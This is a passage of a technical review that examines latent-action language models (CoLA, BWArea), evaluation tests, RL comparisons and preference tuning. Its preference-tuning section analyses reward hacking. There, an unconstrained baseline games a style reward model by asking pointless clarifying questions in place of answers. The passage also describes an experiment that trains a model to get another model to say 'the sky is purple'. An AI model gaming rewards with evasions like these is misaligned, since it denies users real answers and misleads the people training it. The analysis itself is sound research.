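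Suppose the code is a single number, the player's movement has a variance of 1, and a background crowd's movement has a variance of 4. Describing the crowd leaves an error of 1, compared with 4 for describing the player, so training produces a code that describes the crowd. Zhang and colleagues found the same in a simulation with this ratio of variances, where the code captured the background first and no code size excluded it. With a weaker background, the code captured the action first. Random noise spread evenly over all directions did little harm because it does not change which directions vary most.

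The model also explains why the meaning of a code can depend on the scene. For any number α, the code can contribute q + ε + αo to the prediction while the matrix A contributes (1 − α)o. The total doesn't depend on α, so the training loss is the same whether the code describes only the change (α = 0) or also mixes in the current frame o. If it mixes in the frame, the same action gets different codes in different scenes.

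A third result may matter more for text. Zhang and colleagues considered recordings of an expert whose actions depend on the current frame. The world model can predict part of the action from the frame, so the code only has to contain the rest. In their simulation, the code captured less of the action as the expert became more predictable.

If this carries over to language, it is another reason to expect codes to determine details of single tokens and leave out lasting properties such as formality or topic, which the world model can infer from the context. This is only an analogy, because the linear model uses continuous codes and squared error, while CoLA and BWArea use discrete codes and token probabilities.

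Lee and colleagues extended the linear model with a separate variable for the background. They argue that copying is unavoidable because the world model receives only the current frame and the code. Any new background appears only in the next frame, so information about it can reach the world model only through the code. Leaving this information out of the code increases the error that training minimizes.

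In the experiment with two robots, taking the next frame from the second robot's clip reduced the prediction's match to the first robot's real next frame by 7.3 dB, more than a fivefold increase in error. The prediction's match to the second robot's next frame was only 1.9 dB below what the model achieved when both frames came from that clip.

### Which remedies would work for text?

Lee and colleagues tested three remedies on real robot video:

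- using the code from one version of a scene to predict another version, in which the same movement takes place against a different background or with a different robot
- training the code to predict the true action as well
- replacing the raw pixels with the output of a vision network that reacts less to the background

They again inferred codes from mismatched frames and compared the predictions with both possible next frames. The prediction was 0.69 dB closer to the wrong frame with ordinary training, and between 3.2 and 4.0 dB closer to the right one with the remedies. In a separate test on a simulated running cheetah with shifting colours and camera angles, related remedies raised the normalised score from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18, a clear improvement but still low.

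In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, labelling 1% of the data with true actions was enough to make the code capture the action despite a strong background. They also recommend using recordings of less predictable behaviour. They found that shifting both of the encoder's frames by one random amount, and the world model's frames by another, removes the current frame from the code.

Text has no true actions to use as labels. A developer could label some passages for a property such as formality, but would have to decide in advance what the codes should control, which learning from unlabelled text was supposed to make unnecessary. It seems more promising to infer codes from one text and use them to predict another, such as inferring them from a favourable restaurant review and predicting a favourable film review. A code for praise would help with that prediction much more than codes for particular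 words. However, it would be difficult to match positions in one text with positions in the other.

CLAW's penalty could weaken control in text. During training, CLAW's world model also tries to predict the next frame from the code alone, and the penalty adjusts the codes to make this harder. In video, this mostly removes details of the scene from the codes, since "move left" does not reveal what the scene looks like. In text, a code for praise would make "delicious" and "excellent" easier to predict without the context, so the penalty would discourage the stable meaning that a person needs to control the model. Ayalew and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may remove information about the action when the action determines almost the whole observation. CoLA is close to that case because its codes resolve most of the uncertainty about the next token.

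The size of the code also matters. *FlexLAM* (Yoshimoto, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a code that is too small loses information about the action, while one that is too large keeps irrelevant changes. Its method cuts each code to a random length during training, so the early parts have to contain whatever is most useful for prediction. In a simulated 3D environment with very few action labels, one model trained this way outperformed separate models trained for code lengths of 4, 16 and 64. A text version might put broad decisions first and details later, but what is most useful for prediction may not be what a person would choose to control.

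### A swap test for text

Both video tests can be adapted to language models. The versions here are a proposal, not an established method.

The swap test compares the probability of the real next token under the hindsight action with its probability under a random one. With aₜ for the hindsight action and a′ₜ for a code drawn from the policy in the same context, the score is

S = mean over t of [log p_world(xₜ₊₁ | x₁:ₜ, aₜ) − log p_world(xₜ₊₁ | x₁:ₜ, a′ₜ)].

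Drawing a′ₜ from the policy avoids codes that rarely occur in that context. As with ΔPSNR, a model whose output does not depend on its codes scores zero.

For an example, take the contexts "The soup was", "The film was", "The room was" and "The trip was". Suppose that each has two possible next words, one of praise and one of complaint, which are equally likely. There are two codes, and the policy picks each half the time. Compare three models:

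- In the steady model, code 1 gives the word of praise a probability of 90% in every context, and code 2 gives the word of complaint 90%.
- The shuffled model does the same for the soup and the film, but the codes have the opposite effects for the room and the trip.
- The indifferent model gives both words 50% under either code.

In the steady model, the hindsight action gives the real word a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.11 nats. A random code gives it 90% half the time and 10% the other half, for an average loss of 1.20. The swap score is therefore 1.10 nats. The shuffled model has the same score, because the inverse dynamics model has learned which code goes with which word in each context. The indifferent model scores zero.

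A high swap score alone would repeat the mistake of treating predictability as control. The average loss under codes drawn from the policy can't be lower than the loss of the averaged prediction, because the negative logarithm is a convex function. It follows that

S ≥ (loss of the averaged prediction) − (loss with hindsight actions).

If the models have learned their data perfectly, the right-hand side is the mutual information between token and code, which equals the entropy drop. Any model with a large drop will therefore do well on the swap test. CoLA's hindsight loss is 0.45, and the loss of its averaged prediction is probably about 1.86, so its swap score should be at least 1.4 nats. Measuring that score would add little to what we already know from the loss.

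Remainders would score even higher. A wrong remainder rules out the real token, so that token's log-probability is minus infinity and the swap score has no upper limit. The test would need a minimum probability to keep the score finite, and even then a meaningless code would score near the top.

### A transfer test for text

CLAW's leakage score relies on groups of transitions with the same true action. For text, the test has to specify a property instead. Let f be a score between 0 and 1 for that property, such as 1 if the next word expresses praise and 0 if it does not. The effect of code a in context c is the average score under that code minus the average under codes drawn from the policy:

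e(a, c) = E[f | c, a] − E[f | c, a′].

This compares codes within one context, so a code gets no credit for occurring in texts that are full of praise anyway. The agreement of the code's effects over n contexts is then

G(a) = [(Σ e)² − Σ e²] / [(n − 1) Σ e²],

where both sums run over the contexts. The formula multiplies the effects for every pair of different contexts, averages the products and divides by the average squared effect. G is 1 if the code has the same effect everywhere. If the direction of the effect is random from one context to the next, G is about 0 on average.

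In the steady model, code 1 raises the probability of praise from 50% to 90% in all four contexts, an effect of 0.4 in each. The effects sum to 1.6 and their squares sum to 0.64, so G = (2.56 − 0.64) / (3 × 0.64) = 1. In the shuffled model, the effects are 0.4, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.4. They sum to zero and their squares again sum to 0.64, so G = (0 − 0.64) / (3 × 0.64) = −0.33, the lowest value possible with four contexts.

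| Model | Swap score (nats) | Typical size of effect | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.10 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Shuffled | 1.10 | 0.4 | −0.33 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | undefined |

For the indifferent model, the formula divides zero by zero. In a real test, small random errors would make the result arbitrary, so agreement has to be reported with the size of the effect, just as leakage is meaningful only alongside ΔPSNR.

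The result depends on which property is measured. For example, a code might have no consistent effect on praise but consistently produce verbs. Testing 64 codes on 100 properties gives 6,400 combinations, some of which will appear to agree by chance. One should therefore pick the promising combinations on one set of contexts and measure their agreement on another. Running the same procedure with remainders in place of the learned codes would show how much agreement to expect from meaningless codes.

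Each of CoLA's codes lasts for only one token, so a code's effect on the next word may be a poor guide to its effect on a whole reply. A tester could hold the same code for 20 tokens and score the passage, but real text probably rarely gets the same hindsight action 20 times in a row, so the model might write badly under such a sequence. The tester could instead double the policy's probability for one code throughout a reply, rescale the others and measure the same property.

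## Does reinforcement learning over latent actions work better, and what would that prove?

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes closer than sampling random codes to testing whether someone who wants a certain output can get it, because the reward defines a goal and training searches for codes that achieve it. Random codes alone can't test this. Both papers base much of their case for controllability on RL results. They argue that if RL over codes reaches a goal faster, or gets further toward it, than token-level RL on an ordinary model, the codes must be useful for control.

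Inferring controllability from RL results combines two claims that need different evidence. If a policy over latent actions reaches the goal, that is evidence that the codes can reach it, with or without a baseline. If the policy beats token-level RL, that is evidence that the codes make the goal easier to find. It can't be evidence that they reach more goals, because choosing tokens directly can produce any text, while CoLA's codes allow at most 64 next tokens at each step. When token-level RL fails, the algorithm has failed to find text it could have produced.

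A model may also win because it was better before RL began, so the improvement during RL matters more than the final score.

### Three text games

In the BWArea paper, Jia and colleagues trained BWArea and TinyLlama on three games from TextWorld, a platform for text-based games. Each game is a short series of situations. In Treasure Hunter, for example, the player starts in a bedchamber and must choose between "north" and "south" to leave by the north exit. A correct answer earns 1 point and leads to the next situation. A wrong answer loses 1 point, an answer that isn't one of the options earns nothing, and in both cases the player stays in the same situation.

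BWArea got the maximum return in all three games, which was 5 in Custom, 3 in Treasure Hunter and 3 in Dragon. TinyLlama also got 3 in Treasure Hunter, but it got 0 in Custom and Dragon.

TinyLlama may have scored 0 because it never gave an answer from the list. Every response would then get zero reward, and RL would have nothing to reinforce. Alternatively, TinyLlama may have been guessing. With two options, a random guesser makes one mistake on average before each correct answer, so the expected return is −1 + 1 = 0 in every situation. Jia and colleagues report that adjusting TinyLlama's training settings did not fix the problem.

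BWArea's perfect scores show that its codes can produce the right answers, but that was a modest goal. Treasure Hunter takes three short answers, and the prompt contains all of them.

### Seven reasoning tasks

The second set of tests came from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks on which language models once did poorly. Jia and colleagues chose seven and trained both models for eight passes through the data. The table also shows the expected score from random guessing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists 18 possible answers for Coloured Objects and two each for Boolean Expressions and Web of Lies. The other two figures follow from the number of objects in the question.

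| Task | Guessing | TinyLlama | BWArea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about Coloured Objects | 5.6% | 4.3% | 25.0% |
| Boolean Expressions | 50% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (3) | 33.3% | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Web of Lies | 50% | 43.8% | 37.5% |
| Logical Deduction (5) | 20% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Object Counting | free text | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| Dyck Languages (closing brackets) | free text | 0.0% | 12.5% |

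BWArea scored higher on six of the seven tasks, but TinyLlama's 0.0% on Boolean Expressions is suspicious. The answer is always true or false, so a model that wrote "true" every time would get roughly half the questions right. A score of zero almost certainly means TinyLlama never learned to give answers in the expected form.

TinyLlama scored below chance on all five tasks with a fixed set of answers, and BWArea did so on two. TinyLlama averaged 16% across the five tasks and BWArea averaged 40%. A model that learned only the answer format and then guessed would average 32%, so learning the format could account for about two thirds of BWArea's lead.

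RL may even have made TinyLlama worse. Before RL, TinyLlama scored 28.7% on BBH as a whole and BWArea scored 27.7%. After training on these seven tasks, TinyLlama averaged 11.2% on them. The comparison is rough because the earlier test covered more tasks and may have used different prompts, but training on a task should not normally leave a model so far below chance.

The number of test questions is also unclear. BBH has 250 questions for each of these tasks, but scores of 43.8% and 37.5% can't both come from 250 questions. They would fit a test of 16 questions, or a multiple of 16. With 16 questions, TinyLlama would have won on Web of Lies by 7 correct answers to 6. The scores on Logical Deduction fit 40 questions, in which case BWArea would have won by 13 to 7. Jia and colleagues don't explain how they separated test questions from training questions.

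BBH is now dated. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) introduced a harder successor, partly because models can score well on BBH by guessing. Eight of BBH's 23 tasks have only two possible answers, and five more have at most five. Some questions also have shortcuts. In one task about geometric shapes, for instance, the answer is "triangle" whenever the drawing has three line commands.

### Persuading a model that the sky is purple

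In another BWArea experiment, the trained model had to write a message that would make a second model, Llama 3 8B, claim that the sky is purple. The reward was 1 if the reply contained "sky is purple" and −1 if it contained "sky is blue". BWArea succeeded with a message that included the words "I need you the sky is purple to tell me". TinyLlama ended up repeating "exP addA plus exP addA".

This is evidence of reach for one unusual goal and one prompt. It is weaker evidence of persuasion, because Llama 3 could earn the reward by repeating the phrase. BWArea also seems to have poor selectivity, since it produced the target phrase but broke the grammar of the sentence around it.

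Jia and colleagues suggest that the smaller action space made it easier to explore and optimise for such an unrealistic target. A simpler explanation may be that RL made TinyLlama forget how to write English. The procedure they describe changes all of TinyLlama's weights and includes no penalty for moving away from the reference model. BWArea's world model is frozen, so its text stays closer to English whatever the policy does.

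The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is another possible cause. BWArea's policy used a rate of 0.00005 in RL. For TinyLlama, the appendix lists the same rate as for the language world model, but RL doesn't train the world model, so the world model has no rate at that stage. The world model's pre-training rate was 0.0004, eight times the policy's RL rate. If TinyLlama used 0.0004 in RL, that alone could explain the gibberish.

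The BWArea comparisons therefore show that RL over codes worked in a setting where token-level RL largely failed. We have to look at CoLA, whose token-level baseline did learn, to see whether codes beat a baseline that trained properly.

### Learning a format in ten steps

Countdown is a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. In the CoLA paper, Jia and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for the right format, which puts the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags.

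Neither CoLA nor Llama 3.1 used the format at first. CoLA learned it by step 10 and Llama by step 20, but both then reached an accuracy of 10 to 15% on the training puzzles.

This experiment is the clearest evidence of reach in either paper. RL began without any fine-tuning on the task, and Llama's weights and the merge module stayed frozen, so the change came entirely from choosing different codes. The model also had to produce the tags exactly, which a limit of 64 possible next tokens might have prevented. But the prompt probably contained the tags, in which case the model only had to copy them.

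The difference in speed is harder to interpret because RL can't reinforce the format until the model happens to produce it. Suppose that one CoLA response in 200 had the right format at the start, compared with one in 400 for Llama, and that each step used 100 responses. CoLA would then get its first reward after about two steps and Llama after about four, even if both learned equally fast from each reward. The reward curves don't show the actual starting rates precisely enough to separate this head start from any difference in how fast the models learn from each reward.

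The step counts come from one pair of curves, and a different learning rate for Llama might have changed the gap. The two models have different numbers of trainable parameters, so they are unlikely to share the same best rate. The abstract describes the result as halving computation time. That is roughly true of the time taken for the format to appear, since Jia and colleagues found that CoLA's extra parameters added little time per step.

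### How much of the lead came from RL?

For harder tasks, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the same data before RL. CoLA used FTA-P, the variant in which the policy supplies the codes, and Llama used ordinary fine-tuning. CoLA was already ahead before RL began. On the maths data, it led Llama 41.0 to 36.0 on MATH-500, 78.3 to 75.9 on the school-level problems of GSM8K, and 3.6 to 2.8 on AIME, a difficult competition. It also led 52.5 to 48.4 on DROP, a reading test that requires some reasoning.

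Each model then received RL training that rewarded correct answers to problems related to MATH. On MATH-500, CoLA rose to 42.4 and Llama to 38.2. The paper's introduction describes this 4.2-point difference as an 11% improvement, which is relative to Llama's score. But RL narrowed the gap slightly, because CoLA gained 1.4 points from it and Llama gained 2.2.

This calculation assumes that RL started from the fine-tuned models. The paper doesn't state this explicitly for mathematics, but it describes RL as building on the fine-tuned models, so the assumption is very likely right.

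The two agent tasks are ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. ALFWorld involves household chores in a text environment, such as finding an object and putting it elsewhere, and ScienceWorld involves elementary science experiments. Both have "seen" tests, with types of task that occur in the training data, and "unseen" tests, with new variations. The fine-tuning data came from *Trial and Error* (2024), which used 140 seen and 134 unseen tasks for ALFWorld and 194 seen and 241 unseen tasks for ScienceWorld. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) gives 211 unseen tasks for ScienceWorld, and CoLA's percentages are consistent with 211 but not 241.

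With these sizes, one can convert the published percentages into numbers of tasks solved:

| Test | Tasks | Llama, before and after RL | CoLA, before and after RL | CoLA's lead, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 180 → 191 | 205 → 212 | 25 → 21 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 140 | 96 → 96 | 106 → 109 | 10 → 13 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 134 | 91 → 96 | 95 → 100 | 4 → 4 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 194 | 33 → 35 | 48 → 55 | 15 → 20 |
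| ScienceWorld, unseen | 211 | 37 → 33 | 43 → 46 | 6 → 13 |

On unseen ALFWorld tasks, RL raised the scores of both CoLA and Llama by 3.7 points, or five tasks each. On ScienceWorld, RL helped CoLA more than Llama. After RL, CoLA solved seven more seen tasks and three more unseen tasks, while Llama solved two more seen tasks and four fewer unseen tasks.

Across the four agent tests, CoLA led by 35 tasks before RL and 50 after it, so 70% of the final lead was there before RL started. On MATH-500, the whole lead was there before RL. Jia and colleagues may have come to a similar view. In the conclusion of the paper's first version, they credited RL on the latent policy with "more efficient improvement". In the conference version, they replaced that sentence with one that gives first place to fine-tuning the world model under the guidance of the codes.

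The gains from RL are also small compared with the noise. The standard error of each score is about 2.2 points on MATH-500 and five or six tasks on the agent tests. Testing the same tasks before and after RL removes some of this uncertainty, but not the part that comes from using a single training run. Neither paper reports repeated runs or error bars for these results. CoLA solved 15 more tasks on the agent tests, which is encouraging, but a second run could easily reverse that result.

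For the agent experiments, Jia and colleagues ran RL on each environment's "validation task set" because the full training set was too large. They don't specify whether those tasks overlap with the tasks used for the reported results. If they overlap, the gains partly reflect training on the test tasks. That would affect both models, though not necessarily to the same extent.

The gains on unseen ScienceWorld tasks would be the most interesting of these results if they held up. Consistent codes help learning carry over, so a policy that uses them should do relatively well on new tasks. CoLA did on ScienceWorld but not on ALFWorld, where Llama gained just as much.

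None of these scores is impressive in 2026, when the strongest models solve nearly all of MATH-500. Researchers still use ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, for example in *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026), which tests a way for agents to learn from experience. Only the comparison between CoLA and Llama matters for judging latent actions, since both start from the same eight-billion-parameter model.

### Searching over codes

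CoLA's tree search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeats four steps:

1. Start from the prompt and follow the most promising branch of the tree to its end.
2. Add a new continuation there.
3. Generate the rest of the response and score it.
4. Pass the score back to every point along the branch.

To choose a branch, the program computes

Q/N + c √(ln M / N),

where N is the number of visits to that branch, Q is the total score from those visits, M is the number of visits to the point where the branches divide, and c is 0.7. The first term favours branches that have scored well and the second favours those the program has tried less. Suppose that, out of 16 visits, one branch has had 10 with an average score of 0.6 and another has had 6 with an average of 0.5. Their values are 0.97 and 0.98, so the program tries the second branch next.

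Jia and colleagues repeated the steps up to 64 times per problem. A reward model with 72 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-Math-72B, scored the responses, and the program returned the highest-scoring one. They compared plain MCTS with their variant, MCTS-Q, on MATH-500.

| Method | Llama | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| RL, no search | 38.2 | 42.4 |
| MCTS | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| MCTS-Q | 63.0 | 68.2 |

Plain MCTS added at least 23 points to both models, whichever checkpoint it started from. Most of that gain comes from making many attempts and having a much larger model pick the best. CoLA leads by 2.2 points, or 11 problems, with plain MCTS, which is less than its lead without search.

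This is unsurprising, because plain MCTS makes no use of the smaller action space. Each move is a whole sampled run of 64 codes for CoLA and presumably 64 tokens for Llama. There are 64⁶⁴, or about 10¹¹⁶, possible runs of codes. That is far fewer than the number of possible token runs, but still too many for any search to cover a noticeable fraction.

MCTS-Q does use individual codes. It trains an extra network, the Q-function, to predict the final reward after choosing a given code in a given context. The Bellman error is the squared difference between this prediction and the best prediction one step later. If the error is below 0.01, the program treats the outcome as settled and moves ahead by another run of codes. Otherwise, the tree can branch at that single code.

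With the variant, CoLA solved 14 more problems and Llama solved one fewer. Jia and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't suit a large action space. This is plausible, because Llama's Q-function has to predict a reward for each of 128,000 tokens instead of 64 codes, and each training response contains only one of those tokens at each position. They also kept every other setting the same for Llama, so better settings might have narrowed the difference.

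The search results are useful evidence of reach because they show that, for about two thirds of the problems, some sequence of codes leads to a correct answer that the reward model can identify. Jia and colleagues also measured how often at least one of up to eight samples was correct, which is closer to the definition of reach in *GenCtrl*, and CoLA was ahead of Llama on this measure too. On both measures, CoLA started with the advantage it already had after fine-tuning.

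### Other explanations for the lead

CoLA differs from Llama in more than its action space. It generates text with about ten billion parameters instead of eight, and its new parts were trained on at least 100 billion tokens of additional text, including mathematics and code. Either difference might explain why it did better.

Jia and colleagues tried to rule this out with their two control models, the Llama with up to 5 billion tokens of further training and the Llama with eight extra transformer blocks. The second has as many new blocks as CoLA's policy, and they trained only the new blocks. As training went on, both control models fell slightly below the original Llama in the diversity of their text and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Jia and colleagues conclude that neither the data nor the parameters explain CoLA's performance.

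The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion, because the CoLA paper doesn't report how the control models performed on mathematics, agent tasks or RL. The first control model was also trained on at most 2.5% as much text as CoLA's world model. This training changed all of Llama's weights, which can damage existing knowledge, whereas CoLA kept those weights frozen at this stage.

The paper's scores from before fine-tuning are better evidence against extra training as the explanation. CoLA scored 48.75 on GSM8K, and Llama scored 49.51. On MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, CoLA scored 34.20 and Llama scored 39.73. The extra text had therefore not made CoLA better at mathematics in general, and its lead appeared only with fine-tuning.

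It is not obvious why FTA-P should work better than ordinary fine-tuning, since its codes add no information about the next token. The merge module may add capacity to the network that becomes useful when Llama's weights start to change. The random codes may also act as mild noise, which often helps a network generalise. Neither explanation requires the codes to have meanings. Fine-tuning CoLA with one fixed code throughout would test the second explanation and show whether different codes are necessary.

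The main uncontrolled difference in the RL comparison is that CoLA's world model stays frozen, while all of the baseline's weights change. The Llama with eight extra blocks would have been an ideal comparison, because RL could have trained only those blocks while still using tokens as the actions. If it had matched CoLA, the benefit would have come from training a small policy on top of a frozen model. The same confound affects the preference experiments, where much of the argument is about protecting the model from damage.

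Even a clear win over that baseline would leave open whether the learned codes are better than arbitrary ones. To test this, one could divide each token's number by the number of codes in CoLA and use the remainder as its code. The same RL would then train a policy to pick a code, and a frozen Llama would write its most likely token from that group. This model would have as many actions as CoLA and an equally small Q-function, but its codes would have no meaning. If it also learned the Countdown format in ten steps and gained as much from MCTS-Q, the advantage would come from having few actions, and the RL results would give no reason to think that the learned codes are good for controlling the model.

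## Can a preference be imposed without damaging the rest of the model?

A program can check a mathematics answer against the correct one, but it can't use a simple rule to judge whether a reply sounds academic or witty. A developer who wants a particular style usually collects pairs of replies to the same prompts, marks the better reply in each pair, and trains a reward model to predict these choices. The developer then uses RL to train the language model on the reward model's scores.

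### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

In reward hacking, a policy earns high scores by exploiting quirks of the reward model without writing better replies. A common quirk is giving longer replies higher scores. *AutoRule* (2025) describes an experiment in which RL that rewarded only length worked about as well as RL with a learned reward model.

The usual brake is the KL penalty, which charges the policy β for each nat of divergence from a reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the effect as tilting the reference policy toward high-reward replies. For a prompt x, a reply y and a reward r, the best policy under the penalty is

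π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

Suppose the reference model is a million times as likely to answer a question as to evade it. Under this formula, the evasive reply becomes more likely than the answer if its reward is higher by more than β × ln(1,000,000), or 13.8β, which is 0.14 when β is 0.01. In the standard type of reward model, which CoLA also uses, a difference of 0.14 means a 53% chance that people would prefer the evasive reply. A small error in the reward can therefore outweigh the penalty if training continues for long enough, and when β is zero, any error that favors the evasive reply can do so. Developers normally stop training well before the policy reaches the optimum.

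The penalty helps because the reward model is most accurate on replies like those it was trained on. But it limits how much the policy can learn, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" because it restricts how far the policy can move but doesn't correct the reward.

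### Four styles, with and without the brake

In the CoLA paper, Jia and colleagues tested whether latent actions make this brake less necessary. They fine-tuned CoLA and Llama on replies in four styles: academic, business, entertainment and literature. CoLA used FTA-I, the variant with hindsight actions. They then trained a reward model for each style, used it for RL on both systems, and had GPT-4 choose between the two systems' replies to held-out prompts. These are CoLA's win rates over the baseline:

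| Style | KL coefficient 0.01 | KL coefficient 0.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 50.4% | 99.1% |
| Business | 47.5% | 96.2% |
| Entertainment | 84.1% | 89.7% |
| Literature | 73.9% | 99.5% |
| Average | 64.0% | 96.1% |

With the brake on, CoLA's lead comes entirely from entertainment and literature. Without it, CoLA wins almost every comparison, but mainly because the baseline collapses. When Jia and colleagues compared each system with its own braked version, unbraked CoLA won 52.7% of the time and the unbraked baseline won 3.5%.

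Converting the percentages to odds shows how much each change contributed. CoLA's odds of beating the baseline rose from about 1.8 to 1 with the brake to 25 to 1 without it, which is a factor of 14. CoLA's own improvement accounts for a factor of only 1.1. The baseline got much worse without the brake, losing to its braked version at odds of 28 to 1, which is more than enough to explain the rest.

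The paper prints some of the unconstrained replies. In the academic style, the baseline responded to all five printed prompts by asking for clarification. When asked for the longest river in Africa, it asked what "longest river" meant. When asked to translate "Je veux lire un livre" from French, it asked what the user meant by "read a book". It had evidently translated the phrase, so RL had stopped it from answering without removing its ability to translate French.

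The baseline failed differently in the other styles. Its business replies began "As a professional corporate manager" and then mostly answered the question. Its entertainment replies began "Well, that's an easy one!" One of its poems repeated two lines over and over, and another ended in a long string of meaningless tokens.

### Why would a reward model prefer an evasive answer?

The CoLA paper doesn't name its preference data, but the styles and stock phrases match a dataset that Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Everyone Deserves A Reward*. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 instructions as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk show host and a poet. For the academic style, each pair contained the researcher's reply, which was the preferred one, and another persona's reply to the same instruction.

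Both replies in such a pair are usually proper answers. The pairs therefore train a reward model to recognise an academic tone, but not to prefer answers over evasions. A reply that begins "As a researcher, I would like to clarify" could score very well even if it never answers the question.

The results of Cheng, Xie and colleagues are evidence of this weakness. They trained reward models on one style at a time and then tested whether the models could identify the more helpful of two ordinary replies. The models for these four styles were right only 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers first trained the same base model on general preferences, accuracy after the style training was 70 to 73%. The CoLA paper mentions no such general stage, so if it used this dataset, its reward models probably had the same weakness. Better reward models might have prevented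 much of the baseline's collapse without any change to the action space.

It also matters which replies the reward model misjudges. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared reward models with errors in different places and plotted win rate against KL divergence from the starting model. When the errors affected the best replies, results could look acceptable at low divergence, but the win rate collapsed as divergence grew. The academic baseline fits this pattern, since it tied with CoLA when the KL penalty was applied and failed without it.

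### Did CoLA learn the styles?

A high win rate over a model that won't answer questions is weak evidence of style. Two of unbraked CoLA's replies don't sound much like the intended personas. The dataset's prompt for the business persona tells ChatGPT to remember that it is no longer an AI model, but CoLA's business reply to a request to design an algorithm said that, "as an AI language model", it could not. Its academic reply about exam stress began "Sure! Here are some tips".

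CoLA did better in the other two styles. It answered a question about global warming with a poem and compared bacterial transformation to giving old clothes a new look. But fine-tuning had already trained it on replies in these styles, and the paper doesn't compare the models before and after RL, so it is unclear how much of the style came from choosing different codes.

The paper also doesn't specify whether GPT-4 was told which style to look for. The evaluation used AlpacaEval, where the judge normally picks the better reply overall. If Jia and colleagues kept that criterion, CoLA's 99.1% in the academic style may mean only that it answered and the baseline did not. Separate scores for style and helpfulness would have shown whether the result reflects style.

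### Side effects of domain tuning

To measure damage to other abilities, Jia and colleagues tested the models after fine-tuning on each style. The largest changes were on GSM8K, the school-level mathematics test:

| Model | Llama's GSM8K score | CoLA's GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 49.51 | 48.75 |
| Academic | 40.56 (−8.95) | 52.01 (+3.26) |
| Business | 28.28 (−21.23) | 49.20 (+0.45) |
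| Entertainment | 38.29 (−11.22) | 39.20 (−9.55) |
| Literature | 37.60 (−11.91) | 50.49 (+1.74) |

The paper gives the average changes as −13.58 for Llama and −1.03 for CoLA, but Llama's should be −13.33 because the paper lists its academic loss as 9.95. This comparison is the best evidence of selectivity in either paper, though CoLA lost nearly as much as Llama in entertainment, and Jia and colleagues don't explain why.

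Changes on the other two tests were small. On average, Llama lost 0.38 points on MMLU and 0.58 on MathQA, while CoLA gained 0.21 and 1.02. CoLA still scored below Llama on MathQA.

Oddly, Llama lost much more on GSM8K than on MathQA, though both test mathematics. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, whereas MathQA is multiple-choice. Perhaps the tuned Llama could still do the arithmetic but had learned to skip the working in its replies. That would still be harmful, but a prompt with worked examples might undo it.

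CoLA's world model wasn't frozen in this experiment, so freezing can't explain the result. Fine-tuning changed Llama's weights by similar amounts in both systems. Jia and colleagues report an average distance from the starting weights of 5.51 for the baseline and 4.99 for CoLA. CoLA's literary version moved 5.57 and gained on GSM8K, while Llama's business version moved 5.39 and lost 21 points.

A better explanation may be that hindsight actions already contain much of the information about the next token. The world model would then have less to learn about the style, and the policy would learn it instead. Jia and colleagues suggest something similar, but the experiment doesn't measure how well either model learned the style, and a model that had learned nothing would also have kept its old abilities.

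All of these scores come from supervised fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues say in their abstract that CoLA with RL improves on agent tasks without degrading the model's capabilities, but they don't report results on these three tests after RL. Even with the world model frozen, a policy that has learned to pick codes leading to poetry may also pick them for a mathematics problem.

### Selective, or just hard to move?

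CoLA avoided the meaningless tokens that ended the baseline's poem, probably because its world model was frozen during RL. It could have written them only if some code ranked them first.

The academic failure is harder to explain this way, because asking for clarification is fluent and "As a researcher" is a likely opening for a model tuned on a researcher's replies. CoLA's codes could almost certainly have produced the same evasion, but its policy did not learn to choose codes that did. The policy may have found a better way to increase the reward, or it may have learned more slowly.

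CoLA may have kept answering questions because its codes led RL to better solutions, or because it optimised the faulty reward less. Jia and colleagues don't report the final reward scores, which would help to tell these explanations apart. A score as high as the baseline's would support the first, and a much lower score would support the second.

CoLA's 52.7% win rate against its braked version is also ambiguous, since two identical models would each win half the time. But its win rates for individual styles ranged from 44.7% to 61.8%. If GPT-4 judged all roughly 650 held-out prompts in the dataset by Cheng, Xie and colleagues, each of these rates has a standard error of about two points. Removing the brake therefore improved CoLA in at least one style and probably made it worse in another.

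Even when both models are trained with a penalty for changing, the comparison may not be equal. CoLA's penalty applies to its latent action codes, so CoLA incurs at least as large a penalty as the baseline for the same change in its text. A coefficient of 0.01 may therefore have kept CoLA closer to its starting point than it kept the baseline.

Plotting the preference achieved against the distance from the starting model, for both CoLA and Llama, would show whether CoLA is selective. The distance should be the KL divergence between distributions of text, which is easy to compute for CoLA because a token's probability is the total probability of the codes that lead to it. If CoLA achieves more of the preference at the same distance, its codes direct the change more precisely. If the two curves coincide and CoLA just stops sooner, stopping Llama's training earlier would protect its other abilities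 equally well. The plot should also include scores on benchmarks of those abilities, such as GSM8K.

A cheap first version needs no RL. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares reward models by generating several replies, keeping the one with the highest reward, and scoring it with a separate, more trusted "gold" reward. Choosing the best of n replies moves the distribution by at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

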